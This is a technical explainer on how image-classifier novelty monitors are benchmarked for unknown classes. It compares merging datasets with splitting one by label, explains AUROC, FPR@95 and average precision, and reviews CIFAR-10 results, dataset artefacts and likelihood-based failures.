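# Testing whether an image classifier's monitor detects unknown classes: benchmarks made by merging datasets or by splitting one by label

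## How a test for unknown classes is built and scored

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each image to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a widely used training set of small colour photographs, has ten such classes, including airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will give one of those ten labels even to a photograph of an apple, so engineers often add a monitor, which reads the classifier's input, internal activations or output and accepts or rejects its prediction. In an autonomous vehicle or robot, a rejection can trigger human intervention or a safe fallback, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli describe in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

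Testing a monitor requires images of known classes, which the classifier learned to name, and images of unknown classes, which are absent from its training labels. Researchers mainly get the unknown images either by adding a second dataset whose classes do not overlap with the first's, which makes a merged benchmark, or by withholding some classes of a single dataset from training, which makes a split benchmark. Most merged benchmarks come from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the training data. Most split benchmarks come from research on open-set recognition, which means classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones. Researchers score both kinds on the same scales, but a given score can mean quite different things on each.

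### Why the classifier always gives a known class

Most image classifiers are neural networks that end in a softmax function. The network computes one number, a logit, for each class on its list, and softmax turns the logits f₁ to f_N into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_N))

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no probability for an unknown class. The classifier therefore assigns an image of an unknown class to whichever known class has the highest probability. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) shows, among other examples, a picture of rocks classified as a baseball and a fish classified as a hammerhead shark. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do logits of −8, −9 and −10, although the raw support for every class is far weaker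 in the second case.

An extra class called "other" is at best a partial remedy. It covers the kinds of irrelevant images that the developers thought to collect, but Bendale and Boult point out that nobody can train on all possible unknown objects.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that a classifier's winning probability, or maximum softmax probability (MSP), is a poor measure of confidence but still useful to a monitor. A classifier of handwritten digits produced an MSP of 91% when given random noise. But the MSP tended to be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and a monitor can use that difference. The MSP has been the field's simplest monitor score since.

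### From a score to a decision

A monitor first computes a novelty score S(x) for each image x. With MSP, the score can be 1 minus the highest class probability. More elaborate monitors measure, for instance, how far the network's internal activations for the image lie from those for the training images. The monitor then compares the score with a threshold λ. It rejects the prediction if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it if S(x) < λ, as formulated in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark suite covering some 40 methods.

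Lowering λ catches more unknown images but also rejects more known ones. Developers commonly set it so that a high share of known images passes, since those are the images they have. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) caution that a high value on a measure that averages over all thresholds suggests that a good threshold exists, but does not ensure that anyone can find it easily.

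They also judge a monitor differently from most of the benchmarks discussed here. For them, a monitor should reject every wrong prediction, including when the classifier mistakes a bird for an airplane. A test for unknown classes normally counts that image as one to accept, because bird is a known class.

### Three measures on ten images

The following scores are invented. Five images show known classes and five show unknown ones, in order from most to least novel.

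| Rank | MSP | Novelty score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | unknown |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | unknown |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | unknown |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | known |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | unknown |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.16 | known |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.10 | known |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | unknown |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.03 | known |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 | known |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unknown image ranks as more novel than a random known one. Five unknown and five known images make 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The unknown images at ranks 1, 2 and 3 each rank above all five known images, the one at rank 5 ranks above four, and the one at rank 8 ranks above two. That makes 21 of 25 pairs, or 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

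FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones, so lower is better. With only five known images, the monitor must accept all five to reach 95%, which requires a threshold above 0.37. It then also accepts two of the five unknown images, those at ranks 5 and 8, so FPR@95 is 40%.

Average precision needs two more quantities. Precision is the share of rejected images that really are unknown, and recall is the share of unknown images that the monitor rejects. As the threshold moves down the list, one adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the gain in recall. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, write it as

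average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

Recall rises only at the unknown images, by one fifth each time. Precision at those five points is 1/1, 2/2, 3/3, 4/5 and 5/8, and the average is 88.5%.

If the test contains ten times as many known images, with each known score occurring ten times, AUROC stays at 84% (210 of 250 pairs) and FPR@95 stays at 40%, because the monitor and the spread of scores within each group are unchanged. Average precision falls, because ten known images now rank between the third and fourth unknown images, where there was one before, and twenty more rank ahead of the last unknown image. The five precisions become 1, 1, 1, 4/14 and 5/35, which average 68.6%. The average precision of random guessing also falls, from 50% to 9%, because it equals the share of unknown images in the test.

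Ahmed and Courville count average precision's sensitivity to the share of unknown images as an advantage. When unknown classes are rare in use and catching them is the main purpose, AUROC can be high even though most alarms are false. However, two average precisions are comparable only when the tests contain the same share of unknown images. For example, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses one unknown image for every five known ones throughout, so its average precisions can't be compared with those from a test with equal numbers of each.

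### Which outcome counts as positive

Papers differ in how they use "true positive" and "false positive". Some treat unknown images as the positive class, so a rejection counts as a positive result, while others treat known images as the positive class, so an acceptance does.

AUROC is the same whichever group is treated as positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show, because reversing the sign of the score and swapping the two groups leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. The other two measures change. The FPR@95 defined above follows *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which treats known images as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat unknown images as positive, so their measure of nearly the same name is the share of known images falsely rejected when the monitor catches 95% of the unknown ones. On the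 ten invented scores, their version gives 60% and the first gives 40%.

| Measure | 5 known, 5 unknown | 50 known, 5 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| FPR@95, known images positive | 40% | 40% |
| FPR@95, unknown images positive | 60% | 60% |
| Average precision, unknown images positive | 88.5% | 68.6% |
| Average precision, known images positive | 85.3% | 98.1% |

The gap in the last two rows also appears in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on six of the eight subjects in a set of Reuters news stories and tested it with stories on the other two, which made up 4.5% of the test. The area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, was 100% (rounded) when known subjects counted as positive and 56% when unknown subjects did. Readers have to check which class counts as positive even within one project, because the first version of OpenOOD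 (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts known images as positive and version 1.5 counts unknown ones.

### The two recipes

A merged benchmark takes four steps.

1. Choose a labelled dataset and train the classifier on all its classes, or take a classifier that somebody has already trained on them.
2. Use the dataset's own test images, which the classifier has not seen, as the known test set.
3. Choose a second dataset with no class in common with the first, and use its images as the unknown test set. Remove any that show a known class after all, an error called contamination.
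4. Run the monitor on both sets and compare the scores.

In their CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues train the classifier on the standard 50,000 images. They use 9,000 test images as the known set and six other datasets, one at a time, as the unknown set. They divide the six into near unknowns, which resemble the known classes (other everyday objects), and far unknowns, which clearly differ (digits, textures, scenes).

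A split benchmark needs only one dataset.

1. Divide its classes into two groups, for instance six and four of CIFAR-10's ten.
2. Train a new classifier on the training images of the first group only.
3. Use the test images of the first group as the known test set.
4. Use the test images of the second group as the unknown test set.
5. Run the monitor on both sets, then repeat with other divisions and average, since a single division may happen to be easy or hard.

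Researchers choose between merging datasets and splitting one by label largely out of tradition. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) survey both fields in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* and conclude that the two address the same problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel used both methods in one paper, merging datasets for image tests and splitting a dataset by label for news stories.

Merging has the practical advantage of testing a finished classifier without retraining. Zhang and colleagues leave the 1.2 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, unchanged, so anyone can download an existing ImageNet classifier and attach a monitor to it. Splitting ImageNet would require training a new classifier for every division of the classes, and each would cover fewer classes and be one that nobody intends to use.

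Splitting one dataset by label keeps the source of the images nearly fixed, where the source is the collection they come from, with its cameras, search terms, cropping, resizing and compression. Ahmed and Courville favour withholding classes because datasets carry traces of how people assembled them, and a monitor tested across two datasets may be detecting those traces. The source is only nearly fixed because classes differ in more than the object. Photographs of airplanes, for example, contain more sky than photographs of frogs, whoever collected them. Zhang and colleagues object that withholding classes for testing also leaves the classifier fewer classes to learn.

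### Class and source

Researchers distinguish two kinds of change between training and test. A semantic shift is a change in which classes appear. A covariate shift is a change in how images look while their classes stay the same, so the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y|x) does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. Its examples are a bicycle in front of a system that never learned bicycles, which is a semantic shift, and a familiar scene at night, which is a covariate shift.

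Grouping test images by both class and source gives four kinds. The table is meant for comparing benchmarks in this reference and is not standard in either field.

| | Same source as the training images | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | known test set in both recipes | used by neither recipe |
| **Unknown class** | unknown test set when splitting | unknown test set when merging |

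Splitting compares the two cells in the left-hand column, where only the class changes. Merging compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right one, where both class and source change. If the monitor separates the merged datasets well, either change could be responsible, and in some cases simple pixel-colour statistics are enough to tell the datasets apart.

Merged tests lack a control group of known-class images from a different source. If a monitor rejects 80% of the unknown images in a merged test and also 80% of known-class images from another source, the change of source is enough to explain the result. If it rejects only 5% of those known-class images, the unknown classes must account for most of the rejections of unknown images.

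*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest precedent for the table, an experiment that filled all four cells. It used DomainNet, which holds photographs, sketches and other renderings of the same 345 classes, and trained a classifier on photographs of 173 of them. With MSP as the score, AUROC was 75.1% against photographs of unknown classes and 75.5% against sketches of known classes, so the monitor detected a change from photograph to sketch about as readily as a change of class. The paper's own method reached 89.1% on sketches of unknown classes, the merged comparison, and 84.5% on sketches of known classes, but only 69.8% on photographs of unknown classes, where it did worse than MSP. Sketches differ from photographs far more than one photograph collection differs from another, so these figures show that the confusion is possible but don't measure how large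 it is in an ordinary merged benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues add corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet's classes to the known test set, and the monitor should accept them. Including these images lowers MSP's AUROC against near unknowns from 76.0% to 60.8%.

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should accept such images. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an oddly rendered dog something new, and Ahmed and Courville want classifiers to handle changes of camera and compression without raising an alarm. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions in their survey. In medical imaging, for instance, a developer may want predictions only for images just like the training data, and would then want the monitor to reject images of a known class from an unfamiliar scanner.

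## CIFAR-10 tested against digits, scenes and shrunken ImageNet photographs

Many merged benchmarks take their known classes from CIFAR-10 and their unknown images from datasets built for other purposes, such as photographs of rooms or close-ups of house numbers. CIFAR-10's images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so most of the unknown images have to be cropped or shrunk to fit. Partly for that reason, a very simple program can tell several of these datasets from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly without recognising any objects.

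### How the test sets came together

Hendrycks and Gimpel set the pattern in 2016. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested MSP on SUN, which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene, and on images of random noise. AUROC was 95% for the scenes and 97% for the noise. Average precision on the scenes was 97%, but guessing would have scored 67% because scenes made up that share of the test. They offered these pairings as standard tasks and hoped other researchers would beat MSP on them.

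Liang and colleagues did so a year later with a method called ODIN, and many later papers adopted their test sets. Liang and colleagues kept the noise and used photographs from three collections: TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet; LSUN, a scene collection; and iSUN, a subset of SUN. They made two versions each of TinyImageNet and LSUN, one by cropping a random patch from each photograph and the other by shrinking the whole photograph.

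| Unknown set | What it shows | Test images | How the images became 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | patches of photographs from 200 classes | 10,000 | random patch |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | the same photographs, whole | 10,000 | shrinking |
| LSUN (crop) | patches of 10 kinds of scene | 10,000 | random patch |
| LSUN (resize) | the same scenes, whole | 10,000 | shrinking |
| iSUN | scenes | 8,925 | shrinking |
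| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View | 26,032 | already that size |

SVHN was not among ODIN's sets. Other researchers added it, and by 2020 Hsu and colleagues were testing on it alongside TinyImageNet and LSUN.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so random guessing on the full sets gives an average precision of 50% for TinyImageNet and LSUN, 47% for iSUN and 72% for SVHN.

ODIN makes two changes to MSP. It first divides every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying softmax. Suppose a dog photograph gives logits of 10 for dog, 9 for cat, which looks similar, and 0 for two other classes, while an unknown object gives 4, 1, 1 and 1. Ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of 73% and the unknown object 87%, so MSP wrongly ranks the unknown object as more familiar. With T = 1,000, the top probabilities are 25.13% and 25.06%, so the dog ranks as more familiar. At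 high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others, which is 7 for the dog and 3 for the unknown object.

The second change slightly adjusts each pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. Liang and colleagues found that this probability rises more for known images than for unknown ones, which widens the gap between the two groups.

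With a DenseNet, then a common network, ODIN cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on cropped TinyImageNet and from 33.6% to 3.8% on resized LSUN. Liang and colleagues chose T and the size of the pixel change using 1,000 images from each unknown set, which has problems of its own.

### What pixel colours alone achieve

In an appendix, Ahmed and Courville tested how well a monitor could do on these sets with no classifier at all. They modelled the colours of CIFAR-10's pixels with a mixture of three Gaussians, or bell curves, in each colour channel. Such a mixture gives a pixel value v the density

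p(v) = w₁N(v; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(v; μ₂, σ₂²) + w₃N(v; μ₃, σ₃²)

where each N is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the three weights w add up to 1. Combining the densities of all the pixel values gives the likelihood of the image, and the monitor treats images with a low likelihood as unknown. The model uses no class labels and has no information about shapes.

The table compares its average precision with the figures that Liang and colleagues report for MSP and ODIN on their DenseNet.

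| Unknown set | Pixel colours | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 96.84% | 93.8% | 99.1% |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 99.03% | 92.4% | 98.5% |
| LSUN (crop) | 58.06% | 93.1% | 97.8% |
| LSUN (resize) | 99.77% | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| iSUN | 99.21% | 93.1% | 98.8% |

The colour model beats MSP on four of the five sets and ODIN on all three sets of shrunken photographs. It does badly only on cropped LSUN, where guessing would score about 50%. Ahmed and Courville found that those images are mostly patches of uniform colour and texture. They then tried another simple rule, which runs an edge detector over each image and measures the total strength ("energy") of the edges. That alone gave an average precision of about 87.5%. They chose the rule after seeing the unknown images, so nobody could have picked it as a monitor in advance, but it shows that cropped LSUN also differs from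 CIFAR-10 in a way unrelated to objects.

On withheld CIFAR-10 classes, by contrast, the colour model hardly beats guessing.

Ahmed and Courville cite Torralba and Efros's *Unbiased look at dataset bias* (2011) for their point that image collections carry traces of how people assembled them. They therefore doubt that even TinyImageNet, which shows objects as CIFAR-10 does, is a good test. TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

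### Faulty resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found a specific fault in two of the sets. The resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images contain artificial noise from an incorrect shrinking procedure. To show how much it gives away, they built a monitor that measures only how rough an image is. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixel values:

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

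The novelty score is the distance between an image's total variation (TV) and the average TV of the training images. TV is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Four neighbouring pixels with values 100, 101, 102 and 103 add 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the sum, while noisier values of 100, 130, 95 and 125 add 900 + 1,225 + 900 = 3,025.

Tack and colleagues then made corrected versions of both sets with a standard resizing function. Corrected LSUN has 1,000 images for each of its ten scene types. Corrected ImageNet has 10,000 images from a 30-class subset, excluding four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliner and ambulance.

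The table gives AUROC for the roughness score and for three proper monitors. MSP uses an ordinary classifier. "Rotation" uses a network trained without class labels to predict an image's rotation. CSI, the paper's own method, is also trained without labels here.

| Unknown set | Roughness only | MSP | Rotation | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 95.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| LSUN, corrected | 44.1% | 87.5% | 77.7% | 90.3% |
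| ImageNet (resize) | 90.5% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 97.6% |
| ImageNet, corrected | 52.8% | 87.4% | 83.2% | 93.3% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 88.6% | 97.6% | 99.8% |

The roughness score beats MSP on the original sets, but on the corrected sets it falls to near or below the 50% expected from guessing. Resizing is the most likely cause of such a large drop on both sets, though it may not explain all of it because the corrected sets also contain different photographs.

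Faulty resizing can't explain all the results of the colour experiment, because pixel colours still gave 96.84% on cropped TinyImageNet, which was not shrunk. Roughness also separates SVHN from CIFAR-10 fairly well, presumably because close-ups of digits are smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles.

On the corrected images, MSP fell by about 3 points for LSUN and 1 for ImageNet, while the rotation method fell by about 12 and 7. MSP therefore seems to have gained little from the easy cue in the original images, so the presence of such a cue does not prove that a particular monitor relies on it. Although the scores changed, the four methods without labels that Tack and colleagues compared ranked in the same order on the original and corrected versions of both sets.

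Enlarging images can cause trouble too. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of higher-resolution celebrity portraits. AUROC was 99.9% when they enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to match the portraits, and 50.2% when they shrank the portraits instead. The enlarged images were blurry, and the blur alone was enough to separate the two sets.

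### Simple images and high likelihoods

The colour model's failure on cropped LSUN is an example of a wider problem with monitors based on likelihood. These monitors use a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training images and can assign a density to any new image. They reject images with a low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave house numbers from the SVHN dataset a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports the results in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10's training images averaged 3.386, its test images 3.464, and SVHN's test images 2.389. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so encoding one takes about 10,600 bits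 on average for a CIFAR-10 test image and 7,300 for an SVHN test image.

Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

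Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10: its pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. One dimension is enough to see why that matters. Suppose a model has fitted a bell curve with mean 0 and variance s² to its training data. For other data with the same mean and variance v, the average log density is

−½ log(2πs²) − v / (2s²)

A smaller v makes the average log-likelihood larger. If s² is 1, the second term is −0.5 for the training data but −0.125 for data with a variance of 0.25. The narrower data lie closer to the peak of the curve, so on average they are more likely under the model than its training data.

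For a simplified version of Glow, the authors derive a similar expression for whole images. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. SVHN's average log likelihood then exceeds CIFAR-10's by approximately

(12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²) / 2σ²

Here the α's depend on what the network has learned, σ² is the variance of the bell curve from which Glow generates images, and the numbers in front of the α's are the differences in variance. Since squares can't be negative, further training cannot reverse the result. They admit that the derivation is a crude approximation, but it implies that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood. They tested this, and the likelihood rose for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

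Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Simple images receive high likelihoods whatever their content, so the paper proposes a score that corrects the likelihood for complexity, which can be estimated from the size of the compressed image file. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports the same dependence on complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

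Bomatter and colleagues review another explanation, based on the difference between density and probability. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all random draws from it land about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away. An image near the centre can therefore have a very high density and be unlike any typical training image. Some researchers dispute this explanation and attribute the failures to errors in the models' estimates.

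The AUROCs that Tack and colleagues collected from earlier papers show how the complexity correction affects a monitor's performance. The last column is for CIFAR-100, a companion dataset to CIFAR-10 with 100 other classes.

| Score | SVHN | ImageNet (resize) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++, likelihood | 8.3% | 64.2% | 52.6% |
| PixelCNN++, corrected for complexity | 92.9% | 58.9% | 53.5% |
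| Glow, likelihood | 8.3% | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| Glow, corrected for complexity | 95.0% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

An AUROC of 8.3% is far worse than guessing, but reversing the score would give 91.7%. The likelihood separates SVHN's house numbers from CIFAR-10 very well, but in the wrong direction. With the correction, PixelCNN++ does excellently on SVHN but still barely beats guessing on CIFAR-100. A monitor can therefore go from failing the digits test to passing it without getting much better at detecting new kinds of object. The correction sometimes helps more broadly, as it did for Glow, which improved from 58.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100.

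### Gains that depend on the test set

In their ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues randomly divided CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown classes and trained a DenseNet on the 80. They then tested it both on the 20 withheld classes, as in a split benchmark, and on the usual merged sets. The comparison gives some evidence of how much ODIN's success depended on the merged sets.

With MSP, the withheld classes were about as hard to detect as the shrunken photographs. AUROC was 76.6% on the withheld classes, 76.8% on resized TinyImageNet and 77.5% on resized LSUN. ODIN raised AUROC to 91.7% on resized TinyImageNet and 91.8% on resized LSUN, but only to 77.8% on the withheld classes. It also lowered FPR@95 from 84.4% to 46.3% on resized TinyImageNet, but only from 84.1% to 81.1% on the withheld classes.

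In both cases they had tuned ODIN on images from the unknown set being tested, so tuning alone does not explain the gap. For the withheld classes, the best temperature was 1, which leaves softmax unchanged.

The authors expected the withheld classes to be very hard to detect because they are so similar to the known ones. For example, a red pepper produced much the same outputs as an apple. They also measured the distance between the sets' pixel distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is close to 0 for two samples from the same distribution. The distance from the 80 known classes was 0.40 to 0.43 for the cropped sets, about 0.10 to 0.12 for the shrunken ones and 0.057 for the withheld classes. Detection generally became harder as the distance shrank.

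ODIN's gains have two possible explanations. It may respond to the source of the images, including resizing noise, or it may be good only at detecting classes that clearly differ from the known ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the merged datasets differ from the known images in both respects. Either way, most of the improvement that made ODIN well known did not carry over to new classes from the same collection.

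### Why the sets remain in use

These test sets take little work to assemble because the images already exist and don't need to be relabeled. They also range from noise and digits to scenes and objects, which gives testers several chances to find a serious flaw in a monitor.

These tests have revealed some serious flaws. When Liang and colleagues tested MSP on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 95.4% of pure Gaussian noise images (the FPR@95). The AUROC for the same test was 81.8%, which gives no hint of the problem. Pairing CIFAR-10 with house numbers showed likelihood-based monitors rating the unknown images as more likely than the known ones. Ahmed and Courville themselves allow that such tests may be useful as a very preliminary check or for diagnosing odd failures like these.

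A bad score on these sets is therefore more informative than a good one. A monitor that accepts noise or house numbers as readily as photographs of dogs is faulty, but one that rejects the noise and house numbers may just be responding to colour, roughness or edges.

The scores from 2016 to 2020 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small networks and early methods. The problem with the images remains wherever researchers use the original files. pytorch-ood, a software library for this kind of testing, includes a ready-to-run CIFAR-100 version of the benchmark in its *ODIN* example.

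Recent work on generative models still uses the digits test. Bomatter and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA in turn and test each model on the other collections, partly to check that their method isn't biased towards simple images. They shrink the larger images rather than enlarge the smaller ones, to avoid blurring. They also test whether the monitor detects corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They count rejecting these images as a success, although the images show known classes and rejecting them would be a mistake in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet suite.

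Some work on classifiers has moved to larger photographs. In *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) run their main tests on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with separate sets of near and far unknowns. Those tests use none of ODIN's sets.

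## Holding out one CIFAR-10 class at a time

Ahmed and Courville propose replacing the merged test sets with a test that uses CIFAR-10 alone. They train ten classifiers, each on nine of the ten classes, and measure how well a monitor detects images of the class left out. All the images come from one collection, so their source barely varies.

In the round that holds out deer, for example, the monitor ranks CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, of which 1,000 show deer. The score is average precision with deer as the positive class, so random guessing would get 10%. The final result is the mean over the ten rounds. Ahmed and Courville ran each round three times, so every average covers 30 trained networks.

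A few earlier papers had held out classes in turn, but researchers in anomaly detection, a neighbouring field that usually works without class labels, more often treat one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) describe holding out a single class as the harder and less studied test, because the normal images then form many clusters instead of one. Ahmed and Courville advise against treating only one class as normal, arguing that someone who has only one class usually wants to find subtle variations of the same object, not nine unrelated kinds of thing. That version of the test has also become easy. In *Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation*, Deecke, Ruff and colleagues (2020) reached a mean AUROC of 99.0% on it with a pretrained network.

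### Which changes should raise an alarm

Ahmed and Courville base the proposal on the argument that which changes a monitor should detect depends on the classifier's task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise it as a bed. If the object classifier became less sure of beds in kitchens, it would be relying on the background. By the same reasoning, an object classifier's monitor should raise an alarm for a new kind of object, but not for a new camera or a different compression setting. Their examples of new kinds of object are an undescribed species, whose photograph should go to an expert, and an unfamiliar vehicle in front of a self-driving car.

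The opposing view is that an unfamiliar source can warrant a warning on its own, because the classifier may no longer work on it. The best evidence comes from *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained classifiers on 300 kinds of object from DomainNet in five visual styles, then tested them on the same kinds in a sixth style.

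| New style | Accuracy, familiar styles | Accuracy, new style | MSP's AUROC for detecting the new style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw (rapid line drawings) | 69.4% | 14.5% | 80.4% |
| Infograph | 73.9% | 21.9% | 76.2% |
| Clipart | 70.8% | 61.7% | 53.0% |

Rejecting every Quickdraw image would prevent about 85 wrong answers per 100 images and lose 15 right ones. Rejecting every clipart image would prevent 38 wrong answers and lose 62 right ones. So Ahmed and Courville's rule suits clipart but fails badly on Quickdraw's line drawings, even though the classes are the same. MSP's detection followed the loss of accuracy fairly well here, and was near chance on the one style the classifier could still handle. Dang and colleagues would count this as good behaviour, because they want a monitor to reject wrong predictions whatever their cause.

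Training a classifier to flag images from new sources can also make it less accurate on classes it knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain about a large set of outside images, a common way to improve detection. The classifier got better at detecting most unknown classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other collections or had added noise and blur.

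Holding out a class tests only half of what Ahmed and Courville ask for. It measures whether a monitor detects objects from a new class, but because all the images come from the same source, it can't show whether the monitor would wrongly flag known classes photographed with a new camera.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives average precision for each missing class, with the classifier's accuracy on the nine classes it did learn.

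| Missing class | MSP | ODIN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| deer | 49.11% | 53.03% | 95.87% |
| bird | 46.55% | 50.59% | 95.90% |
| airplane | 43.30% | 48.23% | 96.00% |
| frog | 40.91% | 42.21% | 95.65% |
| cat | 38.06% | 38.97% | 97.05% |
| horse | 36.18% | 36.78% | 95.64% |
| ship | 28.35% | 30.61% | 95.70% |
| truck | 27.17% | 28.01% | 96.04% |
| dog | 25.39% | 24.41% | 96.64% |
| automobile | 14.13% | 13.47% | 95.78% |
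| **average** | **34.92%** | **36.63%** | **96.03%** |

An average precision of 35% means that, averaged over thresholds, about one alarm in three is for the missing class. For automobiles it is about one in seven, hardly better than raising alarms at random. The classifier trained without automobiles is as accurate as the one trained without deer, so accuracy on known classes doesn't help predict which new class the monitor will miss. The automobile score is probably low because trucks remain among the known classes and the classifier confidently labels cars as trucks.

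ODIN adds 1.7 points to MSP on average but does slightly worse than MSP on automobiles and dogs. Ahmed and Courville fixed ODIN's settings in advance (T = 1,000 and a very small pixel change) because a developer would have no unknown images to tune on. The pixel-colour model that did so well on merged data averages 11.17% here, about one point above guessing, so the test does remove the crude cues it was meant to remove.

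### Comparing gains over guessing

Many practical problems involve classes that resemble each other far more than frogs and trucks do. To test such cases, Ahmed and Courville built five smaller tests from ImageNet: hound dogs, cars, colubrid snakes, spiders and fungi. They chose these from the twenty ImageNet groups with the most classes, after inspecting the images. They dropped beetles, for example, because the labels "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" sometimes overlapped. They also ran the test on STL-10, which is much like CIFAR-10 but has larger images and far fewer labelled ones.

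The raw scores on these tests are not comparable, because the missing class makes up a twelfth of the dog images but a sixth of the spider images. MSP scores 21.2% on spiders and 18.6% on snakes, which looks like a better result on spiders. Guessing, however, would score 16.7% on spiders and 11.1% on snakes, so MSP gains more on snakes. The last column below divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

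share of possible gain = (average precision − guessing) / (100% − guessing)

| Test | Classes | Accuracy | Guessing | MSP | Gain (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 96.0% | 10.0% | 34.9% | 24.9 | 28% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 85.8% | 10.0% | 21.1% | 11.1 | 12% |
| Fungi | 6 | 88.2% | 16.7% | 42.6% | 25.9 | 31% |
| Dogs | 12 | 85.1% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 15.6 | 17% |
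| Cars | 10 | 77.2% | 10.0% | 21.5% | 11.5 | 13% |
| Snakes | 9 | 69.7% | 11.1% | 18.6% | 7.5 | 8% |
| Spiders | 6 | 68.4% | 16.7% | 21.2% | 4.5 | 5% |

This correction is only approximate. On the ten invented images used earlier to explain the measures, the same monitor achieves 77% of the possible gain with equal numbers of known and unknown images, but 65% with ten times as many known ones. Comparing corrected figures is still much fairer than comparing raw ones.

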